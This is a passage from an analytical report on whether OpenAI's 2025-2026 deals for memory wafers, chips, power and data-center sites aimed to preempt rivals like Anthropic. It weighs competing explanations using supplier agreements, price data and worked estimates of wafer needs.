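| Quantity sought against own need | Above the buyer's highest forecast of its own use | Announced total far above need, contracts closer to it | As much as the company can finance, all for its own use | Forecast sales plus a margin | Yes, if outsiders can estimate the need |
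| Idle or resold capacity | Idle, or resold only to companies that don't compete | Little, because much of it never gets built | Very little, because research uses the surplus | Some after a weak year, resold to anyone | Partly, by who gets the surplus |
| Exclusivity clauses | Supplier agrees not to serve rivals | No need for them | Guaranteed delivery, no ban on serving rivals | Guaranteed delivery, no ban on serving rivals | Yes if one exists, hardly if none turns up |
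| Secrecy or publicity before signing | Secrecy | Publicity, even while terms are open | No clear prediction | Secrecy, to keep prices down | Weakly, fundraising from preemption and demand |
| Binding or nonbinding form | Supplier must hold the goods; buyer stays free if it can | Nonbinding, with a large headline figure | Binding, for large amounts | Binding for the next few years, options after that | Yes, fundraising from the rest |
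| Public against private figures | No clear prediction | Public figures higher | Similar, or private figures higher | Similar | Yes, fundraising from the rest |
| Timing against funding rounds | Close together, because purchases need money | Announcements shortly before rounds | Close together, because purchases need money | Close together, because purchases need money | No |
| Response when supply loosens | Drops the excess | Depends on investors' mood | Buys more at the lower price | Orders later but uses about as much | Yes |
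| Split between research and serving customers | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Research keeps its share even when customers have to wait | Paying customers come first | Yes, transformative AI from ordinary demand |

The most direct test of preemption is to compare how much OpenAI sought with how much it needs, since a company that buys up an input to raise its rivals' costs usually takes more than it can use. OpenAI's need for computing in 2030 depends on forecasts that outsiders can't see. Its need for parts is easier to estimate, because an AI processor uses a fixed amount of memory and the number of processors OpenAI has arranged to get is roughly public.

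The prices OpenAI pays could also help distinguish its motives. *Entry Deterrence in a Duopoly Market* (Dana and Spier, 2007) models two established companies bidding for a newcomer's output. In the model, each company will pay up to the profit it can make from the goods plus the loss it avoids by keeping them from the other. A company buying partly to block a rival should therefore be willing to pay more than its own use would justify. However, OpenAI and its suppliers keep most of their prices confidential.

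An order of normal size could still be meant to preempt rivals. *Entry deterrence by timing rather than overinvestment* (Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that deters a rival by the timing of its investment rather than by overbuilding. OpenAI could order only what it will eventually use, but two years early. That would look almost the same as ordinary caution about long lead times.

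Idle machines are also weaker evidence of preemption than they seem, because a company that follows the newsvendor rule will often end up with a surplus even if it ignores its rivals. How OpenAI used a surplus would be better evidence. Renting it to Anthropic would be strong evidence against preemption, while turning down a good offer from Anthropic and leaving the machines off would make preemption hard to deny.

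An exclusivity clause would be the clearest evidence of preemption, but not finding one is only weak evidence against it. Suppose an observer gives preemption a 10% chance of being a major motive. The chance that such clauses exist might be 20% if preemption is a major motive, since antitrust lawyers would advise against them, and 1% if it isn't. Finding one would then raise the observer's estimate to 69%. Learning for certain that there were none would lower it only to about 8%, and nobody outside OpenAI and its suppliers has read enough of the contracts to be certain.

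Publicity about a purchase helps to separate the motives only if one distinguishes deterring a rival from depriving it of computing power. To be deterred, a rival has to know about the purchase, whereas depriving it works best if the deal stays secret until the supplier has signed. Publicity after signing is consistent with every explanation. Publicity while the terms are still open makes most sense if the company wants investors to hear about the deal.

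Companies often sign a nonbinding letter of intent on the way to a contract, whatever their motive, so what happens afterward matters. If most of OpenAI's letters become contracts of about the same size, they were probably an ordinary step in negotiations. The fundraising explanation becomes more likely if OpenAI lets them lapse after raising money.

Private figures are useful because OpenAI has less reason to exaggerate them. The best would be internal budgets, followed by a filing for a stock market listing, since a company can be sued over false statements in one. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI submitted its filing confidentially, so outsiders could not read it at the time. Press totals are a poor substitute. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) gives a total that differs from several others published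 the same year. Such totals may differ only because they cover different years or one includes options. A gap between public and private figures is evidence of exaggeration only if both measure the same thing.

The timing of funding rounds is the least useful evidence, since purchases and fundraising happen together under every explanation. The same will be true of any large deals OpenAI announces before it lists its shares. Stan reported that it was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion in the listing.

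What OpenAI does after shortages ease will be stronger evidence of its motives. Once any company can buy memory or power, holding extra no longer denies it to rivals and only costs money. A company that had bought to block rivals should give up its excess. One that needed capacity for customers would stop ordering so far ahead, and one with unlimited research uses for computing power would buy more at the lower price. This test works only if shortages ease because suppliers have expanded production. If prices fall because people have lost interest in AI products, OpenAI would cut its orders under almost any explanation.

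How OpenAI divides its computing between research and customers can distinguish two otherwise very similar explanations. If it turned away paying customers month after month to keep its researchers supplied, that would suggest it expects transformative AI, because it would be giving up assured revenue for something it valued more. Neither blocking rivals nor raising money would require that. A high research share alone isn't enough evidence, because any AI company has to keep training new models.

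OpenAI may also have different motives for different deals. It may have signed with Oracle to serve customers and with the memory makers partly to get ahead of other buyers. Applying the tests to each deal is therefore better than looking for one explanation of a trillion-dollar total.

### When a theory fits every number

The fundraising explanation needs particular care because its supporters can fit it to either higher or lower figures, and fitting it after the fact doesn't test it.

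Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that fundraising drives the figures OpenAI makes public. Before the next figure comes out, the observer judges that it is 80% likely to be higher if fundraising drives it and 50% likely otherwise. A higher figure should then raise the observer's belief in the fundraising explanation from 50% to 62%. A lower one should reduce it to 29%, because a lower figure was only 20% likely under that explanation. The observer can't decide after seeing a lower figure that the fundraising explanation made that result 80% likely too.

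Supporters of this explanation can still account for both rises and cuts if they say beforehand when to expect each. They could use a measure of investors' mood that doesn't depend on OpenAI, such as the interest rates its partners pay or how suppliers' shares reacted to the previous deal. They would then predict that OpenAI's public totals rise when investors react well to large plans and fall when they react badly, while its internal plans stay about the same.

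Several findings would count against that version. The strongest evidence would be internal budgets that rose and fell with the public totals, because that would mean OpenAI was reporting its actual plans. Large binding contracts that OpenAI kept quiet about would be nearly as strong, since an undisclosed deal can't impress anyone. It would also count against that version if OpenAI signed such contracts while investors were punishing its partners for spending too much, or if its totals followed its sales more closely than market sentiment.

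Supporters of the other explanations can stretch them too. Someone convinced that OpenAI is buying computing power to deny it to rivals can treat a lack of idle machines as a sign that OpenAI hid its motive well. Someone convinced that AI labs expect transformative AI can read heavy spending, like OpenAI's, as confidence and lighter spending, like Anthropic's, as prudence.

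## Whether OpenAI sought more memory than it could use

Critics who accuse OpenAI of taking supplies to keep them from others most often cite its agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix. The companies named a quantity of memory, which outsiders can compare with what OpenAI's data centers would need.

### What the companies announced

OpenAI, Samsung and SK Group described their agreements differently on October 1, 2025. OpenAI said the two manufacturers planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer start is one silicon disc entering production. Samsung (2025) said OpenAI's demand was "projected to reach up to" that level and that Samsung would help meet it. SK Group (2025), the parent of SK Hynix, also put OpenAI's demand at "up to" 900,000 wafers and left the actual volumes to later talks. Both manufacturers had signed letters of intent, so OpenAI placed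 no orders that day.

Some coverage confused wafers with chips. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ropes in Samsung, SK Hynix to source memory chips for Stargate* reported the figure as 900,000 chips a month. One Nvidia B200 processor contains 64 memory chips, so that would be enough for only about 14,000 processors a month. SK Group said the demand was more than double the industry's capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which makes sense only if the figure refers to wafers.

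The figure also can't have been an order for immediate delivery, because it would have taken about 80% of Samsung and SK Hynix's combined DRAM capacity. Samsung could make 600,000 to 650,000 wafers a month at the time and SK Hynix about 500,000, according to DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift*. Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, said OpenAI was seeking the wafers "in 2029", and an industry source told the Korean press to see the number as an outlook for the next five to ten years.

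It is less clear who came up with the figure. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) calls it a production target, not a binding order. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) describes it as Samsung's estimate of what OpenAI might eventually need. But Samsung and SK Group published the same number on the same day, so it probably came from OpenAI.

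The claim that OpenAI wanted 40% of the world's memory compares expected production in 2025 with a goal for several years later. DIGITIMES traces the claim to the research firm TechInsights, which expected the world to produce 2.25 million wafers a month in 2025. OpenAI's goal of 900,000 wafers a month is 40% of that, but it would be about 29% of output in 2029 if world output grew 8% a year.

### How many wafers OpenAI would need

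*Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), written for the investment firm Contrary, compares the target with OpenAI's needs. The calculation starts from Nvidia's GB200 board, which holds two AI processors and one central processor. Each AI processor has 192 gigabytes of HBM, which takes about 15% of a wafer, so the two take about 30%. The central processor's 480 gigabytes of low-power memory takes another 20%. A board therefore needs about half a wafer.

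A rack of 36 boards draws 120 kilowatts, or 3.3 kilowatts a board, so 10 GW can run about 3 million boards. The memory needed is:

3 million boards × 0.5 wafers = 1.5 million wafers

Burch calculated that OpenAI needed 3 million wafers by multiplying half a wafer by 6 million processors, which counts the memory on each board twice. At the full rate, the target of 900,000 wafers a month comes to 10.8 million a year, and Burch concluded that OpenAI needed less than 30% of that. Correcting the error lowers the share to 14%, which means the manufacturers could supply the memory for all 10 GW in about seven weeks.

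The correction makes OpenAI's target look even more excessive, but changing most of the other assumptions makes it look less so. HBM probably uses more silicon than Burch allowed. 钟 (2026), in *三星李在镕飞赴旧金山密会奥特曼*, an article on a Chinese trade site, says that HBM takes more than three times the wafer area of standard server memory. Burch's figures imply that it takes only 1.9 times as much per gigabyte as low-power memory. Replacing 1.9 with three raises the silicon needed for each board from 50% of a wafer to 68%. Manufacturers also lose more wafers when they start making a new type of memory, and one faulty chip can ruin a whole stack.

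Later processors will carry more memory, but the relevant measure is memory per gigawatt. If a new processor has twice the memory and draws twice the power, a gigawatt of new processors needs no more wafers than a gigawatt of old ones. The same measure applies to the chips OpenAI is designing with Broadcom, because they will use power that Nvidia's processors would otherwise have used. Data centers also need memory for the ordinary servers that store data and run the software AI agents work with.

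Burch also compared one year's supply of memory with the amount needed to fill data centers that would take several years to build. It is better to compare a year's supply with the capacity OpenAI equips in a year. If OpenAI grew by the same percentage each year from 1.9 GW in 2025 to its later target of 30 GW in 2030, it would add about 13 GW in 2030. If it also replaced its 2025 processors that year, it would need memory for about 15 GW.

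The table adds these changes one at a time. All except the corrected starting point and the HBM ratio are deliberately generous guesses.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Wafers per GW | GW equipped in a year | Wafers needed | Share of 10.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burch's inputs, with the arithmetic corrected | 150,000 | 10 | 1.5 million | 14% |
| HBM takes three times as much wafer as ordinary memory | 204,000 | 10 | 2.0 million | 19% |
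| Later processors have twice the memory per gigawatt | 408,000 | 10 | 4.1 million | 38% |
| Ordinary servers add half as much again | 612,000 | 10 | 6.1 million | 57% |
| Manufacturers lose a further fifth of their wafers | 765,000 | 10 | 7.7 million | 71% |
| OpenAI equips 15 GW in the year | 765,000 | 15 | 11.5 million | 106% |

The target exceeds OpenAI's needs unless every assumption is set in OpenAI's favor. At the other extreme, OpenAI would need about 840,000 wafers a year, or 8% of the target, if it added 5.6 GW a year, the average pace needed to reach 30 GW by 2030, and Burch's inputs are right. It seems most plausible that OpenAI would need 2 to 6 million wafers a year, which would make the target roughly two to five times what the 30 GW plan requires.

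But OpenAI had talked about building much faster than that. In a September 2025 blog post, Altman said he wanted to be able to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, though he expected this to take years. At 204,000 wafers per gigawatt, 52 GW a year would need 10.6 million wafers, almost exactly the target. The match may be a coincidence, since it would disappear if each gigawatt needed twice as much memory. Still, it suggests that someone may have set the target innocently, by calculating how many wafers Altman's most ambitious plan would require.

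At $50 billion a gigawatt, building 52 GW a year would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, far more than OpenAI could finance. The target was therefore more than OpenAI could afford to use, though perhaps not more than its chief executive hoped to build. One would expect such a target from a company that believed in transformative AI or wanted to impress investors. It would be evidence of preemption only if OpenAI had tried to take the wafers whether or not it had somewhere to use them.

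### Who would take delivery

OpenAI would probably never handle most of this memory, because Nvidia and AMD normally buy HBM from the manufacturers and attach it to their processors before selling them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026) describes OpenAI and other companies as taking a growing share of memory production by buying millions of Nvidia's processors. On that reading, Nvidia would order many of the 900,000 wafers anyway to fill OpenAI's orders, so adding OpenAI's target to Nvidia's demand would count them twice. SK Group's promise to support OpenAI's "GPU procurement strategy" fits this reading.

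DIGITIMES, citing the Korean outlet Ddaily, reported a different arrangement in which the manufacturers would supply OpenAI directly, bypassing Nvidia. This would make sense for OpenAI's own chips, and it would give OpenAI a reason unrelated to rivals for dealing with memory makers. It could also give OpenAI some control over which processors get scarce memory.

The companies' announcements don't support Burch's claim that OpenAI had agreed to buy raw, uncut wafers, which would be easier to hoard than finished processors. SK Hynix offered HBM and Samsung offered a range of DRAM products, and the industry often measures factory capacity in wafers. A company that took delivery of uncut wafers would still need someone to cut, test and package them. Memory also loses value as newer types arrive, so a stockpile would be an expensive way to hold back rivals.

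### Whether the target was AI on personal devices

Burch thought the most straightforward explanation for the apparent excess was that OpenAI was buying early for future needs. A "sharper interpretation" was that OpenAI was cornering memory to stop people from running AI on their own phones and computers.

Models that run on users' own devices are a real threat to OpenAI. Burch cites an estimate that such models could match the performance of leading models about 12 months after the leading models are released. People who can run a good enough model on a laptop don't have to pay OpenAI, which could be left with unused data centers it built to serve them.

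Memory does limit what those devices can do. A model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs about 14 gigabytes if each parameter takes two bytes. Developers can shrink each parameter to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate but reduces the memory it needs to 3.5 gigabytes. It would then fit on a phone with 8 gigabytes, but barely on one with 4, which also has to hold the operating system and other apps. Burch expected phone makers to cut the memory in their basic phones from 8 gigabytes to 4 because of the shortage. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and would not fit on either phone.

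Supporters of this theory can quote a remark Altman made on a podcast in late October 2026. He said that, with DRAM so scarce, it was "quite terrible" for so much of it to sit in people's own computers, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments*. After a backlash, he said he wanted everyone to have plenty of memory. He argued that shared data centers are more efficient because they can keep their memory busy nearly all the time, while most home computers sit idle for much of the day. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that sells AI from data centers.

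Altman's remark shows which use of memory he prefers, but he made it a year after the letters, so it is weak evidence of why OpenAI signed them. OpenAI has also helped AI spread to personal devices through Whisper, its speech recognition model, which became a standard choice for offline transcription. Burch cites a motive and an apparent surplus but no document or witness, and early buying or a very ambitious plan could explain the surplus just as well.

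### Why memory prices rose

Memory prices were already rising when OpenAI signed the letters. Burch reports that companies worried about tariffs had cut their reserve stocks during the summer of 2025. Fearing US retaliation, Samsung and SK Hynix had stopped selling their old equipment to cheaper manufacturers, which kept usable machines out of production. In September, Sandisk raised its prices by 10%, and within two weeks Micron, the third large DRAM maker, raised its own by 30%.

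DRAM price increases became much larger after October. By early December, DRAM stocks had fallen to three weeks of supply, from 9.5 weeks in July. Microsoft, Google and ByteDance were scrambling for memory that month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *DRAM Deficit* put the price rise in the first quarter of 2026 at 80–90% over the previous quarter. Burch found that prices had risen by more than 600% by February.

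Burch thinks the letters added to the increase, and the timing is consistent with that. But several other things happened at the same time. The largest AI companies were settling their data center budgets for 2026. Manufacturers were moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which uses more silicon for the same capacity. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would use a low-power type of memory in some of its processors, which put it in competition with phone makers for that memory. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that servers' share of memory demand had risen from about 30% to 60–70% during the AI boom.

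Memory supply could not catch up with demand quickly. Deloitte expected the three largest manufacturers to increase their combined capital spending by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027, but a new memory factory often takes three to five years to build.

The price of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, rose by more than 500%, even though OpenAI's letters didn't cover it. An increase that large suggests that the shortage had broader causes than the letters. Demand for DRAM may have indirectly caused some of the increase, because Samsung converted flash production lines to make more DRAM.

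### The reports that OpenAI was not buying

In March 2026, several outlets pointed out that OpenAI had never committed to buying the wafers. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* argued that the letters had misled the industry about demand, and linked them to a cancelled data center expansion in Texas. Its headline contradicts itself, because letters that bind neither OpenAI nor its suppliers don't lock up any memory. Kotaku quoted a widely shared post claiming that OpenAI no longer intended to buy the wafers, but gave no evidence from OpenAI or the manufacturers.

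The Telegraph went further and reported that OpenAI's spending cuts had "hit" memory prices. PC Gamer's *Report claims OpenAI spending cuts have 'hit' memory prices* compared this claim with the prices of a few memory kits the site had been tracking. One had fallen from $410 to $370 and another from $350 to $261, while a third had moved between $515 and $657 since February with no clear trend. PC Gamer concluded that the Telegraph's claim was premature, and noted that factory-level changes would take longer to reach shops.

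Shares in the three big manufacturers fell between 14% and 21% that month, but investors were also reacting to war in the Gulf and to a Google technique for reducing AI's memory needs. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said shortages were getting worse and customers were paying in advance for large orders.

OpenAI responded publicly that it needed more memory. When its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, was asked about bottlenecks that same month, he replied, "Right now, it's memory."

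Events over the following months supported Moore's view. By November, Samsung had sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027, and SK Hynix said that contracts and ongoing negotiations covered its output through 2029. An SK Hynix executive said customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply. The shortage got worse even after the industry learned that no firm orders had followed OpenAI's letters, so other buyers must have accounted for most of the demand.

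### The partnership in late 2026

OpenAI kept working with the manufacturers. Samsung is reportedly supplying the newest type of HBM for Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI designed with Broadcom, according to TrendForce. OpenAI's general manager in South Korea said in September that OpenAI and Samsung had made significant progress on OpenAI's next chips, but did not specify Samsung's role. *이재용-올트먼, 오픈AI 본사서 회동···AI 인프라 협력 논의* (유, 2026) reported that Samsung's chairman was due to meet Altman at OpenAI's headquarters in July to discuss HBM, DRAM and chip manufacturing.

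The largest new agreements named customers other than OpenAI. That same month, SK Hynix planned to supply $750 billion of memory over five years to companies including Nvidia (Gulf News, *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips*). Samsung signed a $200 billion memorandum with Broadcom for memory and chip manufacturing through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*). Some of that memory will presumably reach OpenAI inside chips it buys from Nvidia and Broadcom. These agreements were also preliminary, but they show that the two manufacturers felt free to promise very large quantities to others.

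Altman returned to Seoul at the end of October with a group that included OpenAI's head of hardware. He met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with SK's chairman. Samsung described its meeting as a seminar on AI in management, and neither company announced a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. In September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it lacked the capacity. It would not have turned away its best-paying customers if it had secured 40% of the world's memory and was leaving much of it idle.

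### What a nonbinding letter can deny

The letters left both manufacturers legally free to sell to other buyers. OpenAI also does not seem to have surprised either manufacturer, because both chairmen met Altman together with South Korea's president before the announcement.

A letter can still affect a market if people believe it. Buyers order early when they expect a shortage, and if supply is fixed, a small increase in orders can raise prices sharply. If buyers reduce their purchases by only 0.2% for each 1% rise in price, and they all try to order 5% more than before, the price has to rise by about 25% before demand matches supply again. OpenAI could therefore have raised its rivals' costs for a while without buying any wafers. Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares leap after OpenAI taps Korea for chips* (2025) reported a 12% jump in SK Hynix's shares, which suggests that investors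 took the demand seriously.

Manufacturers may have changed their plans too. The Deep Dive attributes Micron's decision to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, partly to the demand that the letters signaled. Micron cited the growth of AI data centers in general, and it had no letter with OpenAI. If manufacturers responded to the letters by building more factories, OpenAI's rivals would benefit in the long run because they could buy the extra memory. OpenAI asked for this expansion in its announcement, whereas a company trying to keep memory from its competitors would prefer supply to stay fixed.

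OpenAI also had to pay the higher prices unless a long-term contract protected it. The letters set no public price and left the quantities open. TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by another 121% in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to more expensive types. Unless OpenAI has since signed an undisclosed contract, it is no better protected from that increase than the companies it supposedly wanted to hurt.

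## Whether rivals were shut out of chips, power and data centers

OpenAI's letters left Samsung and SK Hynix free to sell memory to anyone. OpenAI's rivals also need chips, electricity and buildings, and being unable to get them would be the most direct sign that preemption had worked. Anthropic is the best case to examine because it ran short of computing power in early 2026 and its securities filing that autumn disclosed many of its suppliers' terms.

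### Anthropic's shortage in early 2026

By April 2026 Anthropic could not keep up with demand for its Claude models. Paying customers were running into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

Most of OpenAI's big deals from autumn 2025 came too late to have caused any shortage of computing power at its rivals. Nvidia and AMD scheduled their first deployments for the second half of 2026, and the Oracle contract takes effect in 2027. The $38 billion Amazon contract is a possible exception, because Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. But it averages $5.4 billion a year, which would pay for less than half a gigawatt at $12 billion per gigawatt.

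Anthropic's growth created a much larger need. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in early April. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025. If half of that served customers, and each dollar of sales kept using the same amount of computing, Anthropic would have needed about 1.6 GW more within four months, compared with OpenAI's entire 2025 capacity of 1.9 GW. Probably no company could have found that much more capacity so quickly, even if OpenAI had bought nothing.

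Anthropic could have ordered more computing power a year or two earlier, but it planned around a low forecast of its own growth. Anthropic (2026) still described its approach to infrastructure as "disciplined" when it announced a large order of Google chips in April 2026.

The premium Anthropic paid for buying late is better evidence for preemption. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If the short-term capacity cost 50% more, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, or 10% of the quarter's revenue. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts that rivals' costs will rise like this when a dominant buyer takes more than it needs.

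A general shortage would also raise short-term prices, and OpenAI was one of many buyers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic still accounted for less than half of the AI computing power in use, though their share might grow quickly. OpenAI therefore probably caused only part of the price increase, and only the capacity it took beyond its own needs would count as preemption.

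The higher prices did not stop Anthropic from growing. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose about 77% in a single quarter (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Higher prices account for some of that increase, but a company shut out of the market could not have increased its spending so fast.

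### Who supplied Anthropic

Several of the companies that sold capacity to Anthropic also sell it to OpenAI.

| Date | Supplier | What Anthropic obtained | Also supplies OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Microsoft | About 1 GW; at least $44.9 billion to 2033 | Yes |
| April 2026 | Google, with Broadcom | About 3.5 GW of Google's chips from 2027; separately, at least $121.3 billion of cloud services to 2033 | Broadcom does |
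| April 2026 | Amazon | Up to 5 GW; at least $110 billion to 2036 | Yes |
| May–October 2026 | SpaceX | Nvidia-based capacity for up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | No known deal |
| July 2026 | AMD | Up to 2 GW, from 2027 | Yes |
| November 2025 onward | Smaller firms, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale | Mostly deals of a few hundred megawatts or less | CoreWeave does |

The minimum payments come from Anthropic's filing, and the sizes of the Amazon and Google deals from the investment site inter.capital. Amazon and Google together account for 11 of the 14.8 GW that Anthropic arranged in the 11 months to September 2026, according to 龙.

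Anthropic's deal with Microsoft is harder to reconcile with preemption. *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates it to November 18, 2025, three weeks after OpenAI and Microsoft announced their own new agreement, and reports that Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI had just promised Microsoft $250 billion, which should have put it in a strong position to ask Microsoft not to supply its closest rival, but either it didn't ask or Microsoft refused.

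AMD also supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though OpenAI can earn a tenth of AMD's shares. By November 2026, the first racks of AMD's new Helios system were running work for Anthropic, OpenAI and others, according to *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026). As a shareholder, OpenAI would profit from some of Anthropic's purchases. AMD also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

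SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was a less obvious supplier because it competes with both labs. It first rented capacity at its Colossus data centers to Anthropic. One of them, in Memphis, Tennessee, has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity, according to IDC (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

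By October the two companies had expanded the arrangement. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity. The agreements cannot be canceled until their initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can again leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then take the capacity back for its own models or rent it to someone else, so this supply is less secure than what Anthropic has under contract with Google and Amazon.

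The smaller deals give some idea of what late buyers had to pay. Nscale, a British cloud company, agreed to provide about 460 megawatts in West Virginia for roughly $45 billion over six years, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*. That is about $16 billion per gigawatt a year. A six-year, $10 billion deal in Norway reported by Forkast covers 133 megawatts, or about $12.5 billion per gigawatt a year. The comparison is rough because the contracts may include different equipment and services. But a buyer could afford even the higher price if its customers paid the $30 billion per gigawatt assumed in the newsvendor example.

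### Looking for exclusive contracts

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom evidently don't stop those companies from supplying Anthropic. It is less clear whether the chipmaker Cerebras is free to do so. It signed a $20 billion deal with OpenAI, about 39 times its annual revenue of nearly $510 million, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). An order that large could take up most of a small supplier's output for years, even without an exclusivity clause. Cerebras also has a contract with Amazon, so the OpenAI deal can't bar sales to all other customers, but it could still bar sales to a named competitor.

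Anthropic's filing describes a different danger. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes its warning that Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. They can also learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Anthropic is responding by arranging more data centers of its own, with partners that provide the land, power and buildings, and has committed to $125.2 billion of rent for them under five-year leases. Relying less on Google and Amazon would not solve Anthropic's supply problems if OpenAI had caused them.

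### Buying a place in the power queue

Electricity should be the easiest input to buy up before rivals can, because new power plants and grid connections take years. Manufacturers of gas turbines and large generators have long waiting lists, so a company that reserved production slots early could delay everyone behind it.

In late September 2026, Anthropic avoided the waitlist for generators by agreeing to take over orders that OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier, had placed with the manufacturer Caterpillar about two years before. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* reported in November that the deal covers 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, along with engineering and construction. OnePWR needed more financing to complete the orders, and Anthropic could provide it.

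The price comes to $2 billion per gigawatt, about 4% of the roughly $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity. Anthropic could have paid several times as much for its place in the queue without greatly raising the cost of a data center. A company trying to deny Anthropic power would have to buy out every holder of an early order who might sell. Anthropic's purchase also left 1.7 GW less generating capacity for other buyers, perhaps including OpenAI, but it can be explained without assuming that Anthropic meant to harm them.

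### Nvidia's reserved sites in Ohio

The exclusive arrangement at the Ohio campus, which OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy, benefits Nvidia. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says the company wants to reserve land, power and buildings at selected sites, including this one, "exclusively" for its own systems.

OpenAI needs Nvidia's support because a landlord is unlikely to accept a 20-year promise from a young company that loses money. Besides the minimum value for the site, Nvidia guarantees specified parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments for about 4 GW of capacity. This guarantee starts in phases as the data centers open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Deutscher reported that Nvidia was also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

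Nvidia could lose up to $105 billion on the site's value, but this is less than it expects to earn in sales. It estimates that each generation of equipment in the first 4.25 GW could bring it $150–200 billion in revenue, and the site can go through several generations in 20 years. If OpenAI stays, the guarantee costs Nvidia very little. The guarantee resembles the cheap option in the earlier table of the costs of denying a gigawatt, except that Nvidia also gets a customer.

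AMD is the most obvious loser, because it cannot sell chips for the site even if OpenAI would prefer them. OpenAI also can't use the site for the chips it is designing with Broadcom, so it has accepted a limit on its own plans in return for Nvidia's credit. Anthropic is not excluded in the same way, because Nvidia says it could offer the capacity to another tenant if OpenAI left, and it lists AI labs among the possible tenants.

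OpenAI's lease keeps its rivals off the site while it lasts. But most of the power will come from a new plant, so the project adds supply as well as using it. The first 0.8 GW, though, relies largely on existing grid infrastructure, and other buyers also want the generating equipment.

### The site OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's conduct in Abilene, Texas, is evidence about its motives and its effect on rivals. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to expand their flagship Stargate campus there after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). The expansion would have increased the site's capacity from about 1.2 GW to roughly 2 GW. Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", but Tom's Hardware noted that Oracle's statement did not address whether the companies had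 dropped the expansion lease.

Meta began considering the site almost immediately, and Nvidia helped it negotiate with Crusoe, the developer. Nvidia also paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and worked to ensure the site would use its GPUs rather than AMD's, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Oracle Scrap Abilene Data Center Expansion as Nvidia Courts Meta*, which summarized Bloomberg's reporting. But Microsoft got the site. Fortune (2026) reported on March 27 that Crusoe would build two data center buildings and a power plant there for Microsoft. In *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026), Epoch AI expects the buildings to provide 672 megawatts for computing equipment by the end of 2027, at a cost of $25.5 billion.

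A company determined to deny capacity to its rivals should have tried to keep this site. It was next to OpenAI's own campus, and a competitor wanted it. Nvidia's deposit suggests that holding it for a while might have been cheap. The deposit was $150 million for about 0.8 GW, or roughly $190 million per gigawatt, less than half the option price assumed in the earlier table.

OpenAI may not have had that choice. Crusoe might have wanted a signed lease from OpenAI and Oracle, and Oracle was already deeply in debt. Losing the site to Microsoft was also less damaging than losing it to Meta would have been, because Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and sells it computing power. Still, OpenAI let the site go when Meta was expected to take it. A change in OpenAI's needs and finances explains that better than an attempt to keep land from its rivals.

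### Searching for small sites

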